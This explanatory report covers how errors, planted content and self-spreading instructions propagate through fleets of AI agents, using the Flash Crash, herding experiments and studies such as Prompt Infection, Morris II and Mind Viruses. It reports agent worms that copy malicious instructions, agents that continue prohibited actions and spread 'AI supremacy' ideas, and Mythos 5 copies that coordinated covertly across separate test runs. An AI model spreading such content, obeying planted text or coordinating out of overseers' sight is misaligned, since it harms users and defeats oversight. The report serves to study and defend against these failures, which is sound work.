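Every trader in a market reads prices and trading volumes, and every trade changes them. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5-6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from the US regulators' official report; *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary. The trading programs of the time, which were not language models, misled each other in much the same way as the agents with the tape shortage.

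The regulators traced the crash to a large investor that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, in effect bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is sensible on an ordinary day, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

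That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Each contract added to the volume every time it changed hands. Suppose 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the selling program offers 9,000 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by passing contracts among themselves, the program offers 18,000, although no new buyer has appeared. The program mistakes repeated trades of the same contracts for additional demand, just as the agent that counts five copies of one report as five reports mistakes repetition for additional evidence.

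Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone in the industry accepted this explanation. The program's rule limited it to roughly a tenth of trading, and the market was falling before the worst minutes began, so the program can't have been the only cause.

### Do AI traders herd?

In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, 2025). Later that year, two Federal Reserve researchers published evidence to the contrary.

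Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. In such experiments, traders take turns to buy or sell one asset. Each has a private hint about the asset's value and can see earlier trades. A trader herds when it ignores its own hint and follows the others. Its trade then adds no new information, but the next trader may treat it as further evidence. The AI agents relied mostly on their own hints. They made rational decisions 61-97% of the time, compared with 46-51% for people, according to Blockworks' *Thursday Links* summary of the study. They could be led to herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, but only when following the others was rational.

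In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested a different danger, that agents might react alike to the same information without following each other. They simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. AI agents replaced some or all of a group of traders that bought and sold at random. When the information was sound, the price stayed closer to the true value as more AI agents took part, for all three models tested.

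The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25-30% too high. When the true value rose to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent that believed the comments would put the value at about $92 to $96 and sell when it should buy. In markets made up only of AI agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. With neutral comments, every order had pushed the price towards the true value. With misleading comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

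The test was severe because the comments were unanimous and told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily the models obey what they read. When all the investors were AI agents, the market also had no investor who had ignored the comments and could profit from buying the underpriced asset. Each condition was run only three times, and the models are now well behind the best. The failure had a common cause and was not a cascade, because the comments did not change in response to the agents' actions.

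Ross and colleagues also compared how seven models traded in 64 scenarios, after removing the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The unexplained part was more similar between pairs of more capable models. Averaging it across an unlimited number of models would reduce its variance only from 0.021 for a single model to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging two independent traders. But the scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the similarity may be sensible reactions to the same information. The study found that sharing a developer made no significant difference, but this evidence is also weak because only about three of the 21 pairs shared one.

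The two studies are compatible. Hansen and Lee found that agents mostly trust their own information over the crowd's behaviour. This protects them from each other's mistakes only if their information comes from different sources. If all the agents start their research from the same commentary, they will still sell together even if they ignore the crowd.

Other experiments have also produced mixed results:

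- *TwinMarket*, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents, produced bubbles as optimistic beliefs spread and fulfilled themselves, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).
- *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models in a small laboratory market with six traders and found that different models behaved very differently. It suggests that earlier, reassuring results may reflect how few kinds of agent researchers had tried.
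- *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders show many human tendencies but act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. A false belief might therefore turn into orders more reliably.

None of this shows how agents behave in real markets. Statistical measures of herding exist, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to live trading by agents or recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

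### Planted content

People or agents can also exploit the loop deliberately, by publishing something false where many agents will read it or by changing something that agents already trust. Ross and colleagues did this when they supplied the misleading comments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes another simulation, in which one trading program controlled what a language model posted on a social feed, and a second trader bought and sold according to the feed's mood. The program learned to manipulate the second trader and raised its own profit by about 50%.

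False content can persist after someone plants it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Ju and colleagues (2024), who altered one agent so that it treated false information as knowledge. The information spread to other agents in a group chat and persisted because agents saved it and later retrieved it as reference material. Removing the first agent at that point would not have removed the claim. Some planted text also leads agents to pass it on, so it can spread well beyond its original readers.

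Agents sometimes leave content for each other with no outsider involved. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across separate test runs. The runs were meant to be independent, but a public page that all of them can edit connects them. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board in a similar way during the attack on Hugging Face.

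The measured effects are large, but they come from simulations in which the targets had little other information. No one knows how far planted content would spread among agents that consult many sources.

### What determines reach

The reach of a false claim depends first on how many agents read it and how many of those believe it. If all 300 purchasing agents read a supplier file that contains an error, and half act on it without checking elsewhere, the error produces 150 bad decisions. But if the agents all run on one model and have similar records, they may all believe half of the false claims and all reject the rest, so each error produces either 300 bad decisions or none.

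How often agents update their information has a less obvious effect. Suppose an error stays in the supplier file for two hours before somebody corrects it, and each agent relies on its last reading until it reads the file again.

| When the 300 agents read the file | Agents that pick up the error | How long each one keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every hour, at staggered times | All 300 | 2 hours |
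| Once a day, at staggered times | 25 on average | 24 hours |
| Once a day, all at 9 a.m. | All 300 with a 1 in 12 chance, otherwise none | 24 hours |

The average exposure is the same in every row, 600 agent-hours (300 × 2, or 25 × 24). Frequent reading spreads the error to the whole fleet but also spreads the correction quickly. Staggered daily reading keeps most agents from ever seeing the error, but they work from older information the rest of the time, which has its own dangers, as Amazon's wiki shows. Reading once a day at the same hour is worst for a company with limited recovery capacity, because the fleet usually avoids the error but occasionally every agent is wrong for a whole day.

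These figures are for agents that replace the old information when they reread the file. If an agent has copied the claim into its own memory, or into an order log that others read, the claim may persist after the correction. In the tape example, the order log and the customer's ticket would still mention a shortage after the supplier file was corrected, and an agent might use either one to put the claim back into the file.

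It therefore matters whether an agent can trace a claim to its source. If each mention of the shortage had recorded its source, the third purchasing agent could have seen that the large order was based on the same note and counted the two as one piece of evidence. Tracing the source would not have shown that the note was wrong, because the website really had displayed no tape, but the agent would have known which page to reload before it bought six months' stock.

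## How errors spread in messages between cooperating agents

A note in a shared file waits for whoever opens it, but a message goes straight to one agent, which usually has to use it in the next step of a job. Many teams of agents work this way, with a planner that divides the job among workers and a checker that reviews what they produce. Suppose the wholesaler uses such a team to order packing tape for December:

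1. A worker looks up how much tape the company used last December. It reports about 1,200 rolls, but warns that the last week's records may be missing.
2. The planner tells a second worker that the company used 1,200 rolls.
3. The second worker finds 1,000 rolls in stock and proposes ordering 200.
4. The checker confirms that 1,200 minus 1,000 is 200, and approves.
5. A purchasing agent places the order.

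The last week's records really were missing, and the true figure was 1,800 rolls, so the company ran out of tape before Christmas. No agent meant any harm. The first worker gave a warning, but the planner left it out, which made an uncertain figure look firm, and the purchasing agent then spent money based on it.

The first worker could have caught the error by searching for the missing week, the planner by asking for it, and the checker by opening the records instead of only repeating the subtraction. The error could also have stopped spreading by luck, for example if the second worker had ignored the planner's figure and used a sales forecast.

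No step in this chain would trigger an alert. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, classed about 75% of the failures it recorded as silent. In these cases, the agents finished normally and gave a plausible but unusable answer, and people noticed the problem only when they read the answer.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 step-by-step records (traces) of agent teams built with seven popular frameworks. They found 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. Six of the types bear directly on how errors spread. Agents lose earlier parts of a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, withhold information, ignore what others tell them, check work incompletely, or check it wrongly. Three of these occurred in the tape order, where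 the planner withheld the warning, the second worker didn't ask how reliable the figure was, and the checker looked only at the arithmetic.

The teams ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now far behind the best. Current models probably lose track of a conversation less often, so the list is a better guide to which failures can happen than to how often they happen.

### Details lost at handoffs

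A planner can't pass on everything it reads, so it may leave out a warning. If each agent in a chain has an 80% chance of passing on a warning, the warning has only a 41% chance of getting through four handoffs.

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loss in 3,600 medical cases. It tested six frameworks in which several AI agents discuss a case, using exam questions, research abstracts and medical images. A separate AI model identified the facts needed for a correct diagnosis and checked whether they appeared in the conclusion. Depending on the framework, 11% to 63% of those facts were missing. The main losses occurred when one agent summarized the others' contributions. Frameworks that allowed a second round of discussion recovered some of the lost facts.

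Frameworks that lost more facts didn't necessarily get more answers wrong. The framework that lost 63% of the key facts answered 87% of the medical licensing questions correctly, while the one that lost 11% answered 66% correctly. A good summary leaves out a great deal, and the next agent may need only the decisive fact. The tape planner's summary was bad because the one thing it left out would have changed the order.

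Handoffs can also add confidence that the evidence doesn't support. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain still produced a confident probability. An agent that receives only a conclusion can't easily tell how much evidence supports it.

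### Trust in the sender

The second worker accepted the planner's figure because it came from the planner. This is usually sensible, since a team would get little done if every agent repeated every other agent's work. But it also means that agents may accept an error because of the position of the agent that made it.

Anthropic suggests that current models trust too readily partly because most of their applications test how well they follow instructions, which gives them little practice in judging who is reliable. In a test where one of four scouts lied, Anthropic compared each model's decisions with two simple policies: believing every report, and ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy.

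An honest colleague's mistake may be harder to detect than the scout's lies, which the other scouts' reports eventually contradicted. The first worker in the tape team may be right 99 times in 100, and the second had no other source to check the figure of 1,200 against. A colleague that tries to persuade is a separate problem.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false claim in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many other agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the claim advanced one agent at a time. The study's mathematical model assumes that an agent is more likely to adopt a claim the more often it receives it. If each message has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, five messages have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5), even if all five senders are repeating the same mistake. The first agent had little reason to doubt a claim in its own instructions, so the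 experiment shows how errors spread through a team, not how often they arise.

### Conformity during discussion

Companies can also let agents discuss a question before they decide, in the hope that they will correct each other. But an agent with the right answer may give it up to agree with the rest.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 7,300 tasks in subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and programming. It examined 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Individual agents' mistakes in reasoning or reading the question were more common in the first round than later. Premature agreement became more common in the second round, after the agents had seen each other's answers. The agents also grew more confident as they talked, even when they were wrong.

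In a sample of 500, 91% of successful discussions also contained at least one mistake. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed discussions. But agents agreed too early in 71% of failed discussions, compared with 20% of successful ones, and kept to a mistaken view of the question in 60% of failed discussions versus 8% of successful ones. Some of this difference follows from the definition of failure, because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has left some mistake uncorrected.

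Discussion still helped on balance. Across six sets of questions, the initial majority answer was right in 39% of discussions and the final answer in 56%. Discussion reduced accuracy only on ethical questions, from 71% to 62%. However, only about a quarter of the corrections to a wrong majority answer came from a minority that had been right at the start. When a minority started with the right answer, the group ended up wrong more than twice as often as right (13.5% of all discussions, compared with 5.8%).

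Gu and colleagues report much more suppression. In their six medical frameworks, a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority in 24% to 38% of cases on average, and won the majority over in 2.3% at most. (The 24% counts a dataset with no results as zero. Without that dataset, the figure for the same framework is 29%.)

These figures are probably too high. The four categories add up to 100% of cases, and all of them involve a disagreement between a majority and a minority. Yet in 69% of the successful cases, every agent was right from the start, so there was no minority. On the hardest dataset, five of the six frameworks were counted as suppressing a correct minority in 75% to 82% of cases, which is within two percentage points of the share of questions they got wrong. The count therefore seems to include many cases in which no agent ever had the right answer.

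Human annotators who read the records of the same 3,600 cases attributed only 5.9% of the failures to suppressed minority views and 19.7% to a gap in the underlying model that led the agents to agree on an error. Both produce a false consensus, but agents with the same gap would have agreed even without exchanging messages. Such gaps may have been unusually common here because all the agents that discussed text questions ran on the same model.

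### When each agent knows something different

Suppose four of the wholesaler's agents must choose between two tape suppliers, A and B. All four know that A is cheaper and delivers a day sooner. Each also knows one thing about A that the others don't: its tape peels off in the cold, it charges for returns, it often sends the wrong width, or it will raise its prices in January. Together, the facts favour B, but agents that discuss only what they all know will choose A.

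Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and Anthropic used the same design in its August 2026 experiments. In 400 trials for each model, groups of four agents discussed two options in a decision about hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, compared with 17% to 36% of the time in groups on the other models.

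A group that tossed a coin would have been right half the time. The weaker groups did worse because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong answer. Ties, which count as misses, may also explain part of the gap. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the agents could work out the answer but failed to pool the evidence. Anthropic compares this with groups of people, who tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Someone who alone knows a fact may never mention it, or may not press it once the others seem to agree.

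In the tape order, an agent accepted another agent's claim too easily, whereas in this failure the group needed to give one agent's claim more weight than the apparent agreement of the other three.

### Team structure and the central checker

How far an error spreads also depends on which agents communicate with each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same computing budget. In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, they debate as equals. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets workers talk to each other. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure.

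Their best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. It is easy to misread this as a ratio of wrong answers. The measure, which they call trace-level error amplification, estimates how much extra work comes from failures of coordination, based on the text that the agents produce. A separate measure, task-level amplification, divides a team's rate of failed tasks by a single agent's rate. The differences there are small:

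| Structure | Trace-level amplification (extra work) | Tasks completed | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the average completion rates. Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. By either calculation, an independent team fails somewhat more often than a single agent, but far less than 17 times as often. Its errors cannot have spread from worker to worker, because the workers exchanged no messages. The trace-level measure had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

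The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial research, which divides into separate questions, centralised teams completed 81% more tasks than a single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, they completed about half as many as a single agent. Some of those teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, when a single agent could have done the whole job in three steps.

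Central coordinators were best at catching missing information. Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16–25% for single agents. Numerical errors fell less, from 21–24% to 18%, probably because a coordinator that sees everyone's work can notice a gap or a contradiction between two workers, but one worker's wrong sum may not contradict anything the others wrote.

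*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of how much a central checker can help. Each of n workers does one part of a job and makes an error with probability p, and the checker catches each error with probability d. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]^n

If ten workers each err 2% of the time, an unchecked job contains an error 18% of the time. A checker that catches three in four errors reduces this to about 5%.

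The formula assumes that the checker never introduces errors. Suppose that 3% of the time it misunderstands the job and spoils all ten parts. The chance that the job contains an error rises to 7.7%, still well below the 18% without a checker. But the average number of bad parts per job is now 0.35, compared with 0.2 without a checker. If one error ruins the whole job, the company should use the checker. If each part is a separate order that is usable on its own, the checker makes matters worse because it is a single point of failure, replacing scattered mistakes with an occasional complete failure.

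If the checker runs on the same model as the workers, d may also be close to zero for the errors they share.

A checker's access to evidence may matter more than its place in the team. Pitre and colleagues found that adding a hierarchy made teams switch between answers less but did not reduce failures overall. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly help either, as expected when the extra voters share the same errors. Letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that required several facts. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software because a program can test their output and errors surface quickly. There is no comparable test for a long-range plan, so an early mistake affects every later step. The checker in the tape team could have caught the error by opening the sales records, but it had only the planner's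 version of them.

### Too much trust and too little

Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical, an obvious response to the tape order, would worsen the opposite failure, in which agents reject correct messages. An agent that doubts every message will reject some errors, but it will also reject the warning from the one colleague that knows the tape peels off in the cold. If 95% of colleagues' messages are right, an agent that ignored them all would avoid five errors in every hundred messages but lose 95 correct reports.

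How much an agent should trust a message depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose three agents tell the planner that the company has enough tape, and a fourth says it doesn't. The fourth counted the boxes, a method that gives the right answer 95% of the time. The others each relied on a forecast that is right 70% of the time. Assume both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the three agents used separate forecasts, the fourth is right with a probability of about 60%. If they all used the same forecast, the probability is about 89%. The planner receives the same four answers in both cases, so it can't decide well without knowing what each one is based on.

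Anthropic's results suggest that models can improve at both group decisions and resisting false reports. Mythos 5 did best in the group decisions and also held up well against the lying scout, choosing correctly about 85% of the time in each test. A model that was only more trusting, or only more suspicious, should have done better in one test and worse in the other. However, this is only one model, and its groups still fell well short of a single agent with all the facts.

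Anthropic also found that every model it tested could explain that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't necessarily evidence, but the models didn't act on this unless someone prompted them to. Asking an agent whether it understands these points is therefore a poor test of how it will treat another agent's messages during a task.

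## Instructions and ideas that spread from agent to agent

An ordinary mistake usually stays within the job where it started. The wrong figure for last December's packing tape reached only the agents working on that order. Self-propagating content is text or other input that leads an agent to pass it on to other agents, so it can spread beyond the original job. Suppose a supplier's agent tells one of the wholesaler's purchasing agents about a new ordering tool and asks it to tell every agent it works with. If the purchasing agent saves the tip in its memory and repeats it, the tip can reach support and software agents that have never dealt with the supplier.

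Content that spreads from agent to agent can start in three ways. An outsider can write it as an attack. An agent can recruit others for its own goal, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. Or an idea can spread without anyone intending it, as when agents copy a useful shortcut from each other's notes. The origin matters for preventing the next case, but the same arithmetic describes how all three kinds spread once they have started.

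### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects:

R = agents contacted × chance that a susceptible agent adopts the content and passes it on × share of agents that are susceptible

If each affected agent contacts 8 others, all susceptible, and 10% of those adopt the content, R is 0.8. The first case leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases including the first. If 20% adopt it, R is 1.6, each round is larger than the last, and an outbreak can grow until it runs short of susceptible agents. Making half the agents immune brings R back to 0.8.

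When R is close to 1, a small increase in R greatly increases the total number of cases. If 12% of contacts adopt the content instead of 10%, R rises from 0.8 to 0.96 and the average total rises from 5 cases to 25.

An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. At an R of 1.6, the content dies out about 30% of the time because the first few agents happen not to convince any others. If it does spread widely among the wholesaler's 1,000 agents and they contact each other at random, it reaches about 640 of them. A company could therefore see a few attempts die out and wrongly conclude that its agents are safe.

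The number of contacts an affected agent makes depends on how long it stays affected. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) divide the rate at which an affected agent contacts others by the rate at which agents recover or are isolated. An agent that contacts two others a day and stays affected for four days makes eight contacts. If the company resets it after two days, it makes four, and R halves, as it does when half the agents are immune.

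Wu and colleagues also separate R from the chance that harmful content arises in the first place. If the wholesaler's fleet makes 100,000 decisions a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful content, such content will arise on about 10% of days. Better training might make those days rarer without changing how far the content spreads once it arises.

### Why a monoculture gives content more hosts

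Agents running on the same model tend to be susceptible to the same content. Suppose there are two models, and a message convinces 20% of the agents it reaches on one model and none on the other. The wholesaler doesn't know which model is susceptible. If it splits its fleet evenly and the agents mix freely, R is 0.8, and a first case leads to about 5 cases in total. If it puts every agent on one model, it has an even chance of choosing the immune one and having no outbreak. Otherwise R is 1.6, and the message will probably reach about 640 agents.

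The expected number of susceptible agents is 500 under both plans, but on average an attempt affects about 225 agents in the single-model fleet and at most 5 in the mixed one. A common cause, here the shared weakness, can therefore determine how far a cascade spreads.

Running agents on different models limits the spread less if agents on different models rarely contact each other. If all the purchasing agents run on the vulnerable model and contact only each other, R within their department is still 1.6.

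The evidence conflicts on whether more connections between agents help ideas spread. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly three agents passed on preferences for ways of solving problems. Each agent's influence on any single other agent was below 1, so a preference faded along a chain. When all three were connected, the combined figure was about 1.4 and the preference grew, although this rests on only a few runs. By contrast, *Corrupting Ties* (2026) found that dense connections limited the spread of bias among agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small model. One possible reason is that a well-connected agent also hears from many unaffected agents and may drop the bias as a result. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats every contact only as a chance to adopt the content.

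In *Corrupting Ties*, bias had far more influence when it started in a central agent than in one at the edge of the network, as did the false claims in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks. An average R can hide such differences between agents.

### The demonstrations of 2024

Three studies in 2024 showed that content can spread itself from one agent to another. One of them, Agent Smith, used simulated agents whose models could read both images and text. According to Wu and colleagues, an adversarial image placed in one agent's memory spread to others as the agents interacted in pairs. The study's title gives the number of agents as one million.

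Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that malicious text instructions can copy themselves across connected language-model agents, much like a computer virus.

The Morris II study, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, takes its name from the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. The study tested email assistants that automatically stored incoming mail and looked it up when they wrote new messages. Text from one email could therefore end up in a later one and reach another assistant.

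In a system like that, the surrounding software does much of the copying. It stores the text word for word whether or not the agent agrees with it, so a high rate of spread doesn't necessarily mean that agents are easy to persuade.

### Mind Viruses

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether agents would spread ideas by persuading each other in ordinary messages. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or held fellowships there. The team used an automated search to find content that spread well and tried it in two settings.

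In one setting, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent an ideology and a drive to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. The ideologies were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. At the end, each agent wrote what mattered to it in a memory file, and another model scored the file from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an agent as affected only if its file scored 3.

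The benign ideas spread on nearly every model. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents left their coding tasks to design software for translating whale calls, and planned to contact whale researchers. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Affected agents often discussed converting or "purging" the others, including in conversations between agents that had not been given the idea at the start. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

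The ideas spread much less over two hops. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, the ideas often got no further than that second agent.

In the other setting, a chain, two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their conversation history, so content could survive only in their files. Each newly affected agent then met fresh ones, for up to ten hops. The rate of spread dipped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant, so spread does not always fade with distance, though it commonly does. The difference from the coding team probably comes from the search, which had selected the coding team's content for direct contact and the chain's content for surviving two hops.

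The ideas changed as they passed from agent to agent. After being passed on several times, one message about the dominance of American technology became a message about depending on a type of processor and operating system. A call for AI rights became only a practice of greeting the next agent as a fellow mind. These weakened versions spread just as well as the originals, so a company that searched only for the original idea could miss most of an outbreak.

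The researchers also tested content that told agents to do something, from saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Its spread depended heavily on where an agent stored it. Some agents put it in the file that the software loads into their standing instructions at the start of every session, while others put it in an ordinary file:

| Agent passing on the content | Share of affected agents | Succeeded | Never really tried | Other agent didn't adopt it |
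| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent, set up by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, content in standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, content in an ordinary file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Weighting the two kinds of later agent by their shares gives a success rate of about 50% per meeting. R would therefore reach 1 if each affected agent met about two others. With 8 meetings, R would be 4, and stopping an outbreak would require more than three-quarters of the agents to be immune. These figures are for the most successful content the search found, mostly on models that the researchers chose partly because they were susceptible.

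Other models and conditions gave much lower rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the content into the first agent's instructions, the agent deleted it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action content as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so general ability is a poor guide to resistance.

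Agents with no task or defined role were the easiest to affect. Having a task helped mainly by distracting agents that had already adopted the content, so they didn't pass it on. Agents were also more cautious when the researchers told them that the messages came through a social network.

The most effective protection was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning it about ideas that promote their own spread. This stopped the spread almost entirely, even when the researchers repeated their search with the warning in place. Warned agents sometimes persuaded an affected agent to remove the content from its instructions, so the protection extended to other agents.

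Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found no content that could spread through posts by persuasion alone. Other posts diluted the content they tried, and agents' reposts didn't convince any more agents. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such content but no sign of much success.

### Spread through ordinary documents

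Personal assistants can pass content to each other even if they never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants read and wrote reports, plans and code for their own users, and the users shared these files. Every assistant in a group ran on the same model.

In tests with groups of 30 assistants, the researchers planted malicious content in three documents. Each assistant affected early on affected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, a direct measurement of R. The content eventually reached 60–80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those on the two most susceptible models.

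About 53% of affected assistants did not affect any others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. In one run, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 of the simulation's time steps. Resetting an assistant's memory wouldn't have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have picked up the content from the document again.

These figures depend on an attacker-controlled outside service that restored the full text at each step. In a test without the service, on a different model, affected assistants omitted the content from 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. The high values of R therefore apply to companies that let assistants send files to unknown services.

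Harmful content also spread less far here. Among assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna, the usual mixture of content reached a fourth hop in 24% of runs, compared with 8% for content that would weaken security or falsify records. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share fell from 76% to 39%, but 91% of assistants still adopted the harmful content.

### Work already under way, and bad company

An agent may refuse to start something harmful but continue it if another agent seems to have started it. Wu and colleagues tested this in 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or handling financial records. When agents had a legitimate task, they did something harmful in at most one of the scenarios. The researchers then gave them a record of unfinished work in which the next step was a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Agents on the four main model setups carried out the action in 40–95% of scenarios.

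As a control, the researchers asked for the same action directly. The unfinished work produced 5 to 45 percentage points more harm than the direct request, so the effect came partly from the record and not only from the harmful goal. The researchers ran each scenario only once per condition. They also presented the record as the agent's own earlier work, which probably made it more persuasive than a message from a stranger. The experiment measured adoption, which is one factor in R, but didn't test whether the agents would pass anything on.

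Chang, Luss and colleagues at IBM looked for a more gradual change. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), they had three agents play five rounds of games in which each could cooperate or betray the others. Before and after each game, one ordinary agent answered yes-or-no questions designed to measure traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people. In some games all three players had ordinary instructions. In others, one of the ordinary agent's opponents had malicious instructions and one had benevolent ones. The table shows how the ordinary agent's Machiavellianism changed, in percentage points:

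| Model | All players ordinary | One malicious, one benevolent opponent | Same opponents, instructions repeated | Same opponents, instructions and traits repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

The games with three ordinary players serve as a control. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more Machiavellian even without a malicious opponent, so competition alone caused part of the drift. Only the additional change in games with a malicious opponent suggests contagion. That change was large for Llama, but the other two models showed little sign of it.

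Repeating an agent's original instructions made the drift worse, which makes sense because those instructions told it to be a competitive player. Chang and colleagues got much better results by also reminding the agent of traits it had shown before the game, using statements such as one about treating people with kindness. However, these statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so an agent that has just read that it values kindness may say so in a questionnaire without behaving any better. The study also followed only the exposed agent, so it doesn't show whether a changed agent would change others.

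### Bias in seemingly unrelated text

Filters for harmful instructions can miss influences that don't look harmful. Language models can associate a number with an unrelated idea, so telling a model to favour the number also makes it favour the idea. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect could pass along a chain of six agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They told the first agent to love a certain three-digit number and to spread that love. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal.

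For numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the model normally did, and the sixth agent named them about three times as often as normal. The researchers discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which made up less than 1% of the total.

Talking about any number could change the answers, so the researchers ran the same test with ten random numbers. Compared with random numbers, the linked numbers made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name lions and the sixth about twice as likely. The effect was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals.

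The effect on truthfulness was very small. In a chain of three agents, the last one answered 73.8% of questions correctly when the number was associated with wrong answers, and 74.2% when it was associated with right answers. The model scored 78.7% without any such conversation, so discussing either number lowered accuracy by at least 4.5 percentage points, compared with the 0.4-point difference from the hidden bias.

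Weckbecker and colleagues note that these links are specific to each model, so a number that makes one model favour lions may do nothing to another. Monoculture therefore matters here too, because a bias of this kind can only take hold in agents running a susceptible model. But an agent on a different model might still repeat the number and carry the bias between two susceptible agents without showing any sign of it. Switching half the fleet to another model might then reduce the number of affected agents but reduce the spread less than the simple formula suggests. The study didn't test mixed fleets.

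### How serious the danger is

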